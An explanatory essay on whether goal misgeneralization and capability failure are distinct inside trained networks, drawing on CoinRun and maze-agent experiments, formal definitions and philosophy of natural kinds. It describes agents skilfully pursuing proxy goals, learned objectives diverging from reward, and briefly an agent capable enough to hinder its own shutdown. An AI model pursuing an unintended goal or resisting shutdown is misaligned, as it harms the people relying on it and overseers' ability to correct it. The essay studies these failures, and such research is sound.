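# Whether goal failure and capability failure are separate things inside a trained network

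## Two ways a trained agent can fail

In goal misgeneralization, or goal failure, a trained agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers intended. AI safety researchers contrast this with capability failure, in which the skills themselves stop working and the agent gets stuck or acts at random. Both terms describe how an agent behaves when tested, and they may or may not match a division inside its neural network.

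### The agent that ran past the coin

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. ACM describes agents as "entities that perceive and act". Reward is a signal the agent receives, in practice a number, and training makes behaviour that has earned reward more likely. For example, in the simple video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and other obstacles, and finishes by touching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which the agent gets a reward of 10 for touching the coin and no reward for anything else.

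*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network that plays the game. The network receives a single image of 64 by 64 pixels and returns a probability for each of nine actions, and the program draws the next move from these probabilities. This function from observation to action is the policy. The network also outputs a value estimate, which forecasts the reward still to come. The training algorithm uses this estimate to judge whether a move turned out better or worse than expected, but the policy does not use it to choose moves. The reward function specifies that the coin is the goal, but no programmer writes this into the network. The network has only its weights, the adjustable numbers that training nudged in whatever direction had brought in reward.

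A program generates each level afresh, so memorizing a sequence of moves is of little use. Hilton and colleagues found that networks trained on a fixed set of 100 levels completed more than 99.9 percent of those levels but only 62 to 64 percent of new ones, while networks trained on 100,000 levels completed about 99.3 percent of new ones. The new levels still came from the same generator and resembled the old ones statistically. A distribution shift is a harder test because the agent faces situations that differ systematically from those in training. The agent is then out of distribution.

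Langosco and colleagues produced such a shift with one small change. In training, the coin always stood at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, they put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before but earning little reward. The reward was meant to teach the agent to collect the coin, which was the intended goal, but the agent pursued the proxy goal of getting to the right, which had coincided with reward in training. Nothing in the training levels separated the two goals. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of those levels, the failure became much rarer. Even agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end were still somewhat influenced by it, since they missed it less often than a policy that took no account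 of coins would have.

Running right and running to the end wall look the same in an ordinary level, so further tests are needed to tell which proxy an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But its value estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on that estimate. The agent's actions and value estimate tracked different proxies, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that a network has a single goal.

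The same researchers trained a second agent to find cheese in randomly generated mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one such agent, trained with the cheese always within a five-by-five patch at the corner, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split, and found that the agent took the route to the cheese in about 71 percent of them. They could predict its choice with 82 percent accuracy from three measures of distance, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the routes split.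 Whether this agent tends to go to the corner therefore depends on the layout of the maze, so "the agent wants the corner" is a rough summary of its behavior.

More recent work suggests that regularities of this sort are common, at least in small agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to seek one coloured shape, or two in succession, and then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects that training had given it no reason to rank. They used some of the pairs to fit a single score to each object, then used the scores to predict choices in the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often about 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agents can therefore behave consistently out of distribution, and a list of their preferences can describe that behaviour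 compactly and accurately.

### Agents that simply break

In slides on their CoinRun work, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure by altering the contrast of the image the agent receives. They count an agent as failing in capability if it dies or gets stuck, and so reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level, and as failing in its goal if it reaches the end without getting the coin.

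Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in a single agent. The agent moves through a three-dimensional landscape and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing some for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they kept the view normal but replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot, steering skilfully around obstacles while losing reward. The agent could observe its past reward, so it had evidence of the mistake.

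That experiment also shows why people concerned with safety care about the difference. An agent that does nothing or moves at random in this landscape usually scores 0 or 1, while the agent that competently followed the wrong guide scored far below zero. Langosco and colleagues argued that a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one poses only the risk of accidents. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, gave the example of an agent skilled enough to hinder attempts to shut it down, and concluded that we might prefer some systems to be totally confused in new situations rather than competent. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* suggested prioritizing goal failures, since capability failures may well fade as systems grow while goal failures may get worse.

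The argument concerns how bad each failure would be, not how often each will occur. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examined frequency by giving language models the same questions and tasks many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the share of error due to variance does not show how much error there is. A model's errors can consist almost wholly of variance while it still pursues aims contrary to ours, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent by the same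 measure because it does the same thing every time. The objection seems right. Bias and variance also do not correspond to goal failure and capability failure, since an agent that gets stuck in the same spot on every attempt has a consistent error but no real goal. The models in the study, among them Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, are also much less capable than those of late 2026. The result is a reason not to assume that every failure of a capable system will be purposeful, but it does little to weaken the argument about severity.

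### From inner objectives to outward behaviour

The distinction began as a claim about what goes on inside a network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a special case, a trained network that itself searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented within it. The objective it acquires in training might agree with the reward on the training data and diverge from it elsewhere. In the paper's example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may reliably go to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that its "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". They were explicit that whether something is an optimizer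 depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, and they thought that many trained networks would also work without search, as collections of finely tuned heuristics.

Mikulik's note, from the same collaboration, developed the remark into a scheme that replaced a single scale of robustness with two axes, roughly capability and alignment. Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way yet to measure either axis. In 2020 Hubinger named the axes capability robustness and objective robustness in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. A commenter there doubted that the two would be clearly separate, expecting performance to improve smoothly with more data, computation and model capacity. Langosco and colleagues first called their finding an "objective robustness failure". They later adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" from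 Shah and colleagues, partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification, which means rewarding the wrong thing, whereas the reward in CoinRun was correct throughout.

The definition changed along with the name. Langosco and colleagues ask whether an agent behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, and Shah and colleagues state that their definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally. This made the idea usable on any agent researchers could test, without first examining the inside of its network. It also dropped Hubinger and colleagues' requirement that the definition refer to the mechanism inside the network.

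### Tools for looking inside a network

Restoring that tie is a task for interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. A network processes its input in layers, and each number it computes along the way is an activation. In networks that handle images, a learned filter passes over the image and produces a grid of activations called a channel. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations about halfway through, or 32,768 numbers in all. A researcher can record or change any of them while the network runs.

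A probe is a small model that reads information from a network's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many inputs for which some fact is known, such as the position of the cheese, and trains the probe to recover that fact from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the information is present in those activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies planning in a game-playing agent, cites two standard references on the method: Alain and Bengio's 2016 paper on linear probes and Belinkov's 2022 survey of the method's promise and shortcomings. An important limitation for questions about goals is that a probe may recover the position of the cheese from a network that never acts on it.

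Ablation is a more direct test of what a network uses. The researcher removes or overwrites part of the network and observes which abilities disappear. Hilton and colleagues did something similar when they altered the weights of their CoinRun network to blind it to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, failures from hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, with no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. But the change only partly blinded the network. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the unaltered network, it failed on them in 32 percent of levels, so the altered network must have had another way of detecting them. Such redundancy is a recurring problem for ablation, since an ability may survive the damage because a second mechanism supports it.

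In an activation edit, a researcher changes chosen activations during a run, but not the weights, and observes how the agent's behaviour changes. Making the agent head for a new place this way is called retargeting. Mini and colleagues partly achieved this in the maze agent by changing a single activation.

### Does the network divide where the behaviour does?

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the split between goal and capability "a sensible abstraction from a behavioral standpoint", then describes a remedy for both kinds of failure. Its agents propose their own targets and estimate which ones they can reach. Better estimates reduce capability failure because judging whether a target is within reach draws on the agent's understanding of what it can do. They also reduce goal failure because the agent favours bad targets less often.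 This does not prove that the two failures share a mechanism, but it shows why an engineer may not be able to tell which part of a network to repair from how a failure looks.

Does the distinction between goal failure and capability failure exist in a trained network itself, or only in our description of it? It exists in the network if one part or variable sets what the agent pursues while others supply the skill of pursuing it. Three kinds of agent make the question hard. The first heads expertly for the wrong object because it mistakes that object for the right one, as Hilton and colleagues' network once briefly mistook a yellow-brown patch of background for a coin. The fault could lie in its goal or in its perception. The second has a goal defined over features that its own perception computes, so a shift that distorts those features disturbs both what it pursues and what it can do. The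 third has no separable objective, meaning no part that sets what it pursues and could be changed without affecting its skill. A candidate is the kind of policy in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a decision tree trained with its goal always in the top-right corner. The tree consists only of branching tests on what the agent observes, with each path ending in an action.

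## How goal failure and capability failure are defined

Researchers have proposed two main definitions of goal failure. One compares a goal-seeking explanation of an agent's behaviour with a mechanical one, and the other depends on what the agent could do after a little more training. Neither refers to any part of the network, and both define capability failure mostly as poor performance that isn't goal failure.

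### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues built their definition on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which tried to calculate how agent-like a system is. The paper starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we can explain the same system either mechanically or by attributing beliefs and desires to it. It formally defines a device as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent as something that pursues some goal well, though perhaps not perfectly. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground, because the wish doesn't explain the stone's curved path. A thermostat is a borderline case, since a rule for switching on the heating and the aim of keeping a steady temperature are about equally simple descriptions of it. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without looking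 ahead, but "it wants to win" is still a far shorter description of the network than its list of weights.

Langosco and colleagues apply this idea to a trajectory, written τ, which is the sequence of situations and actions that a policy produces. They work out how probable the trajectory is under a mixture of agents and under a mixture of devices:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), summed over candidate reward functions R

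P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d), summed over candidate devices d

P(R) and P(d) are priors, the weights each candidate has before anyone observes the behaviour. P(τ | d) is the probability that device d produces trajectory τ when run in the environment. Computing P(τ | R) requires an assumption about how well an agent pursues its reward. A common assumption is that each trajectory's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of the reward it earns.

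A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the out-of-distribution test and P(τ | agent) is greater than P(τ | device) on average over its trajectories τ. The same calculation ranks the candidate goals R, because P(R | τ) is proportional to P(τ | R) · P(R).

The researchers tested this in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Every accessible square was a candidate goal, with equal weight. The devices were fixed rules that chose each move from the previous move and the kind of square ahead. Both agents and devices could make errors, and the researchers averaged over all error rates from 0 to 1. The table shows the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation, and a difference of one unit means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

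| Behaviour | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved (goal failure) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from an unfamiliar start (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

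The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability of being an agent is P(τ | agent) divided by the sum of P(τ | agent) and P(τ | device). For the goal-failing policy, the gap between 14.1 and 30 gives odds of about 8 million to one in favour of an agent. Its reward is also low, because the goal is elsewhere, so it meets the definition of goal failure. For the capability failure, the gap of 3 between 72 and 69 would give a probability of 0.047. The table's 0.0674 corresponds to a gap of about 2.6, and rounding can explain the difference.

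That last verdict is weaker than it looks. The capability failure consisted of 50 steps in random directions, unless the trajectory ran into the memorized route, in which case it followed that route to the goal. Any particular sequence of 50 random choices among four directions has a probability of (1/4)^50, whose negative logarithm is 69.3. The device mixture explained the walk about as well as random guessing would, and the agent mixture did slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues found a similar result with 100 random moves, where the device mixture scored 141.64 and the agent mixture 144.11, compared with 138.6 for guessing.

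A system can also be classified as a device because the device model explains its behaviour very well. Orseau and colleagues tested a system that moved straight ahead and turned whenever it met a wall. It scored 20.09 as a device and 45.55 as an agent, where lower is better, yet it had not lost any skill. If such a system earned low reward, the definition would put it in the same class as the random walker. So a system can fail to count as an agent without having lost competence, although the gridworld test treats the first as a sign of the second.

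None of these gridworld tests involved a neural network. Langosco and colleagues scripted the trajectories and designed the goal-failing one to match the behavior they had seen in their maze agents. A table listing the move toward the corner from every square would produce the same path and get the same score as a network that represented the corner as its target and planned a route there. Goal failure in this sense therefore does not imply that the system has a goal stored anywhere inside it.

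### What the agent could quickly learn to do

Shah and colleagues define both goals and capabilities in terms of tasks. A model is capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning might mean rewording a language model's prompt or training the model further on a small amount of data. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model already does the corresponding task well, with no tuning at all. Goal misgeneralization then requires three things of the model in the test setting:

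- it is capable of the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Their definition treats a goal as a kind of capability, one that the model exhibits without tuning, and doesn't require the model to represent the goal internally. Goals and capabilities then differ only in how much tuning the model needs to perform the task. This doesn't imply that they occupy different parts of a network.

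Shah and colleagues' simplest example is an assistant that books flights. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it involves flying at night, then picks the flight with the highest score. The user dislikes all three, with true weights of −1, −5 and −3. But the user's past bookings are also consistent with weights of 1, −5 and 2, and the assistant happens to learn those, so it chooses expensive night flights. Shah and colleagues count resetting the three weights as quick tuning, so the assistant is capable of booking the right flight and its mistake is a goal failure. It is not capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because none of its features records that. The example relies on three known numbers that set what the assistant pursues, and we can't assume that a trained network contains an equivalent.

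Their trained agents are less clear-cut. In one grid game, an agent earns reward for collecting apples, loses it when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on the long episodes, but it did not ignore apples. Shah and colleagues placed its goal in the middle of a spectrum between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were around. The definition is yes-or-no, so somebody has to decide how well an agent must do a task before its behaviour counts as consistent with the goal of doing that task.

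Langosco and colleagues' definition does not require the model to be capable of the intended goal. Shah and colleagues added this requirement because they would call the failure one of capability if the model could not achieve that goal in the test setting.

### The standard capability failures

The standard examples of capability failure corrupt what the agent observes but leave the world and the task unchanged. Shah and colleagues gave their agent an upside-down view, and Langosco and colleagues altered the contrast in CoinRun.

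The flipped agent is harder to classify under Shah and colleagues' definition. A little training on flipped images might well restore its skill, since the landscape has not changed. If so, the agent is still capable of the intended goal in their sense, and the only reason not to call this a goal failure is that the agent pursues no other goal. But it could be described as pursuing the goal of staying near the top of the map, where it got stuck, since it does that extremely well.

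Shah and colleagues can exclude this reading because they only choose examples where the attributed goal is a non-trivial task that the model performs nearly as well as possible. This condition is sensible, but it is not part of the formal definition, and readers have to judge what counts as "non-trivial". The gridworld calculation has a similar weakness. Its candidate goals include every accessible square, so if an agent is stuck in a corner, that corner could have been its goal. Only the comparison with devices, such as a rule to keep pushing in the same direction, counts against that explanation.

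### Measuring return on the proxy goal

The mixtures are rarely usable in practice because, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, a useful prior over goals is hard to choose and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. In CoinRun they instead counted capability failures on the training levels and goal failures on the test levels, so their rate of capability failure does not measure how often skills broke down under the shift.

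*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) offers a more careful check. It studies a training method that seeks out the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. It calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen margin. In one of the paper's mazes, a mouse gets reward for reaching cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. Levels with the cheese in that corner are non-distinguishing, and most others are distinguishing.

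When a policy does badly on distinguishing levels, two other returns are measured. The first is its ordinary return, the total reward it earns, on non-distinguishing levels, which shows whether it is competent there. The second is its proxy return on distinguishing levels, calculated with a reward for reaching the corner that was not used in training. If both are high, the policy has kept its skills and is using them to pursue the proxy.

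With standard training on randomly generated levels, the mouse showed goal failure until distinguishing levels made up about 10 percent of the training set. Its ordinary return stayed high throughout, and its proxy return was high where its true return was low.

The check is harder to apply when the proxy goal is vague. In another environment from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the mouse needs keys to open chests and gets reward only for opening chests. They found the proxy goal difficult to define there, so they reported the average number of keys the mouse carried. The distinguishing levels have at most three chests within reach, so a mouse that carries more than three keys is probably giving keys too much priority. The check also revealed a loss of skill in policies trained only on levels with many keys and few chests, which did not achieve high return on levels with few keys and many chests.

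This is much better evidence than low reward alone, because it shows what the policy does instead. But it can only confirm a proxy that the researchers thought of. If a mouse skilfully pursued some third goal whenever the cheese was away from the corner, it would score badly on both the true goal and the proxy, and its skills would seem to have failed.

### Two cases where the definitions disagree

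Suppose designers train a mouse in mazes where the cheese is always in the top-right corner, but the image they give it mistakenly omits the cheese. The mouse learns to go to the corner. When the designers move the cheese, it still takes the shortest path to the corner every time. This is a goal failure by Langosco and colleagues' definition, since reward is low and the agent mixture fits the path far better than the device mixture does. But Shah and colleagues' definition makes it a capability failure, because no quick tuning could send the mouse to the cheese when its input contains nothing about where the cheese is, just as the flight assistant had no feature for daytime flights.

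A second mouse might see the cheese, ignore it, and take exactly the same paths as the first. Langosco and colleagues' definition must classify both mice the same way. Shah and colleagues' definition can distinguish them if the second mouse would quickly learn to use what it sees. Real agents can come close to this situation. Shah and colleagues trained their own CoinRun agent, which earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible.

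The definitions can also disagree the other way round. Suppose an agent is trained in mazes where following the wall always leads to the cheese, then tested in mazes where it doesn't. The agent follows the walls flawlessly and misses the cheese. If its trajectories resemble those of Orseau and colleagues' wall-follower, the device mixture fits them better than the agent mixture does, so this is not a goal failure under Langosco and colleagues' definition. It is still a goal failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, as long as the agent could quickly learn to seek the cheese and wall-following counts as a non-trivial task.

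Which definition is more useful depends on the purpose. Both mice are skilled at getting somewhere their designers did not intend, so the argument that goal failures are more dangerous applies equally to both. This favours Langosco and colleagues' definition. But an engineer repairing the mice needs to know that only one of them lacks an input, and only Shah and colleagues' definition makes that distinction.

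### What the analyst has to choose

To apply Langosco and colleagues' definition, an analyst must choose a set of candidate goals, a set of devices, priors over both, and a model of how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. Shah and colleagues' definition needs no priors, but the analyst must decide which other goals to consider, what counts as doing a task well, and how much tuning still counts as quick.

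The choice of candidate goals has drawn the most criticism. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider a mouse in a maze that seems to want cheese. It might want this piece or any piece, either to eat now or only to secure for later. If the maze contains no cheese, every strategy is equally good for getting it, so an observer can't distinguish pursuing cheese from wandering at random. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, only an indication of how well a formal model fits a system.

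They mainly criticize the measure that *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) defines relative to a chosen goal or set of goals, but their point about choosing goals applies equally to the agent mixture. Analysts can reasonably disagree about which candidates to include, but those who agree on the candidates and the priors will calculate the same number, so the results are not arbitrary.

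Changing only the prior can change whether a system is classified as an agent or a device. Orseau and colleagues tested a system that headed for a magenta balloon and then turned towards a green one. It scored 64.49 as a device and 92.14 as an agent with a single fixed goal. A lower score means a better fit, so the system was classified as a device. When they used a prior that allows an agent to change goals occasionally, the agent score fell to 30.30, and the same path became strong evidence of an agent. They call the resulting probability "subjective" because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

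They also point out a limit of one very general prior, which covers all computable devices and gives shorter programs more weight. A program that interprets descriptions of agents is itself a device, so any agent can be described as a device by adding that interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on the length of the trajectory. Under this prior, an agent explanation can therefore do better than a device explanation only by a bounded margin.

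Later proposals make some of these choices differently. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to be optimal for the training objective during training. In the new situations, the agent must be optimal for some other objective and very far from optimal for the original one. This definition uses no priors or tuning and, like the earlier ones, concerns only behaviour. But few real agents are optimal for anything. For example, the maze agent that went sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner was not optimal for reaching either.

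*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the idea of imperfect skill and measures how fully an agent uses the skill it has:

goal-directedness = (actual score − baseline score) / (score with full use of its capabilities − baseline score)

The baseline is a policy that does not use the agent's capabilities. An agent that does its best and still fails scores 1, while one that could do much better scores near 0. This distinguishes an agent that lacks skill from one that isn't pursuing the goal, but only if the researcher can measure the relevant capabilities independently. A score above 1 means the researcher has misjudged those capabilities.

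The definition also depends on how much tuning the analyst allows. With no tuning, a network is capable of the intended goal exactly when it already behaves consistently with that goal, so goal failure is impossible by definition. If the analyst allows unlimited training, almost any sufficiently large network with the right inputs is capable of the intended goal, so requiring capability excludes very little. The useful range lies somewhere between, and Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

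Even so, this requirement is more closely tied to the network's internals than any other part of the two definitions. How quickly a network learns a task depends partly on what its weights already compute, so two networks that behaved identically in every test can have different capabilities.

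## What it would mean for the split to be a joint in a network

The split between goal failure and capability failure is a joint if it exists in the network itself and not only in our description of it. Goal and skill could be divided more or less deeply, so the question of whether the two failures are separate has several possible answers.

### Joints and kinds

The metaphor of a joint comes from butchery. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation), Socrates recommends dividing a subject "where the natural joints are" rather than breaking parts as a bad carver would. His example is love, a word that covered two different things in a pair of earlier speeches. Both speeches treated love as a kind of madness, but one described a love that deserved blame and the other a love that was divine.

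Even for real animals, the metaphor of carving at the joints gives less guidance than it seems to. *Plato's joints* considers animal joints as a butcher and as a biologist would, and argues that the body has no single natural division into skeletal parts.

Philosophers of science often expect a joint to be more than a convenient place to divide things. On Richard Boyd's influential account, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. De Canson argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that a disease's symptoms, response to treatment and prognosis go together because of its pathophysiology, the process going wrong in the body. For an agent's failure, the symptoms are its behaviour, the prognosis is the harm likely to follow, and the treatment might be more varied training. The pathophysiology is whatever happens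 inside the network, which could differ between two agents with the same symptoms.

Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that Boyd's account requires convention because people must decide which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one ends and another begins. *In Response to Craver* (2016), a blog post on the debate, quotes his point that we may lump or split the same kind depending on which mechanism we consider. In the case of goal failure, if the relevant mechanism is a training process that rewarded a proxy, every mouse that runs to the corner has the same failure, but if it is the computation that selects the mouse's moves, a mouse that plans a route to the corner may have a different failure from one that follows a list of rules.

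The relevant mechanism inside a network is the computation that turns observations into actions. Researchers still have to choose what to count as a part, which mazes to test and how much loss of skill to ignore. They can then find out by experiment whether a particular network divides between goal and skill, and the answer may differ between networks.

### Three grades of separation

A mouse controlled by a small network might run to the top-right corner of any maze, taking short routes and backing out of dead ends.

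In the strongest version of the split, goal and skill sit in **separate parts** of the network. One group of activations holds the coordinates of a target square. Another takes the layout of the maze and any target, and works out the next step. Damage to the first group would leave the mouse without a target, but it would still navigate well if a researcher supplied coordinates. Damage to the second would make it navigate badly in every maze, even with the target's coordinates intact. Goal failure would then consist of wrong coordinates, and capability failure of faulty route-finding.

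Biology has systems like this. In *What Is a Mechanism?*, Woodward (2002) describes how the bacterium *E. coli* controls the enzymes it uses to digest lactose. One gene makes a protein that blocks production when there is no lactose, and other genes carry the instructions for the enzymes. If a mutation disables the controlling gene, the bacterium still makes the enzymes correctly, but it makes them whether or not there is lactose to digest. A mutation in one of the other genes can leave it unable to make one of the enzymes.

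In the middle grade, goal and skill share the same parts but are **separate variables**, and a researcher can change each while holding the other fixed. Suppose two of the mouse's activations, x and y, together carry two pieces of information:

t = x + y (if positive, head for the right corner; if negative, the left)

w = x − y (if positive, back out of dead ends; if negative, get stuck in them)

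With x = 3 and y = 1, t = x + y is 4 and w = x − y is 2, so the mouse heads for the right corner and escapes dead ends. Subtracting 4 from both activations changes t to −4 and leaves w at 2, so the mouse heads for the left corner as skilfully as before. Lowering x by 2 and raising y by 2 from their original values leaves t at 4 and changes w to −2, so the mouse heads for the right corner but gets stuck on the way. Neither activation is the goal or the skill, and setting x to zero changes both t and w. Someone who removed activations one at a time would conclude that goal and skill were inseparable, even though the right combined changes to x and y can alter either one alone.

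This grade follows Woodward's requirement that the components of a mechanism be modular, meaning that it is possible in principle to change how one component behaves without changing how the others do. If changing one supposed component always changes another, we have probably divided the mechanism in the wrong place. His simplest example is a block sliding down a slope, with acceleration

a = g sin θ − μ g cos θ

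where g is the strength of gravity, θ is the angle of the slope and μ measures how rough the contact is. Greasing the slope lowers μ and leaves the pull of gravity alone. Moving the slope to a place with weaker gravity lowers g. This also reduces the force of friction, because the block presses less heavily on the slope, but the rule relating friction to pressure stays the same. What has to stay fixed is the rule, not the quantity it produces. Likewise, a new target may change almost every move the mouse makes, but its skill is unchanged if it still finds short routes to whatever target it has.

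Independence is often a matter of degree. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is heat in an insulated building, where each room behaves almost independently over a short period but depends on the others over a long one, though only in an aggregate way. A network could be similar. A new target might immediately reduce the mouse's skill slightly, and further training towards that target might then change its skills much more, because it would practise different routes. A researcher testing for separate variables should therefore measure an edit's side effects rather than assume there are none.

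In the weakest grade, the split is only a **useful pattern** in behaviour. This mouse runs on thousands of small rules, each linking a local arrangement of walls to a move. Together they bring it to the top-right corner of nearly every maze, but no rule or combination of rules represents the corner. The same rules take it there and keep it out of dead ends, and a researcher would have to rewrite most of them to send it elsewhere. "It heads for the top-right corner, and does so skilfully" is still a good description, because it predicts the mouse's path far more briefly than the rules do.

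In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that patterns of this sort are real. He shows six images of 900 dots each, all produced by printing the same five black bars with different amounts of random noise. On his account, a pattern exists in the data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every dot. "Ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions" is usually shorter. The noisiest image has so many exceptions that this description is no shorter than the list, so the bars are no longer a pattern in the data. Similarly, if predicting an agent's moves from its supposed goal required almost as many exceptions as moves, the distinction between goal and skill would not reach even the weakest grade.

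The same data can also contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. One uses a simple pattern that is often wrong, the other uses a complicated pattern that is wrong less often, and both can get rich. Similarly, one observer might predict a mouse's route from a single goal and another from two competing tendencies, and at this grade neither has to be wrong. If the observers were instead making claims about separate variables, a researcher could look for those variables.

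Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett replies that an orderly pattern can emerge from many small details, with no matching process behind it. Goal realists and goal reductionists in AI safety disagree in a similar way.

### The natural-category argument

Langosco and colleagues give an argument that might seem to favour a joint. They call goal misgeneralization "a natural category" on the grounds that it has distinct causes and poses distinct problems. Spelled out, the argument is:

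1. Goal failure has distinct causes.
2. Goal failure poses distinct problems.
3. A type of failure with distinct causes and distinct problems is a natural category.
4. Therefore goal failure is a natural category.

They leave the third premise unstated, but the conclusion needs it.

Langosco and colleagues propose two necessary conditions for goal failure, which support the view that its causes differ from those of capability failure. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, since agents otherwise tend to memorize sequences of moves that fail elsewhere. A proxy must also correlate with the intended goal during training but diverge from it later. These conditions are not sufficient, because the network and the training algorithm must also be biased toward the proxy. This bias may arise because the proxy depends on simpler features or offers more frequent feedback. The researchers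 compare this with evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness but left them caring more about food and love than about the number of their descendants.

This premise is only partly convincing. The CoinRun results support the condition about proxies, since goal failure became much rarer once a few training levels had the coin elsewhere. But the condition about robust skills does little to identify a distinct cause, because an agent without such skills could not show goal failure. Misleading correlations can also cause capability failures. If every training maze had brown walls and the mouse learned to detect walls by their colour, it would keep running into grey walls. Goal failure differs in that the misleading correlation concerns what earns reward, not how to get around.

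The premise that goal failure and capability failure are distinct problems is stronger. A skilled agent with a wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one, and the two failures can need different remedies. Training on CoinRun's endless supply of new levels gave the agent robust skills but did not stop it from ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues conclude that preventing the failure takes "diversity of a different sort", which here meant levels where the coin and the end wall were apart.

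Even if we accept every premise, we can't conclude anything about the network's parts. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, distinguishes three things that can underlie a phenomenon: the parts that produce it, its relations to its surroundings, and the history that led to it. The causes that Langosco and colleagues describe are mainly in the agent's history, and the problems they describe are mainly in its effects on its surroundings.

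These outward differences matter for deciding whether there are two kinds of failure. A person's two kidneys are separate mechanisms, and either can fail without the other, but they do the same job, so Craver sees no reason to recognize two kinds of filtering. He also notes that the principle he examines, which splits a kind when its mechanisms prove distinct, allows two kinds to share a single mechanism. Goal failure and capability failure could share a mechanism inside the network even though their histories and consequences differ.

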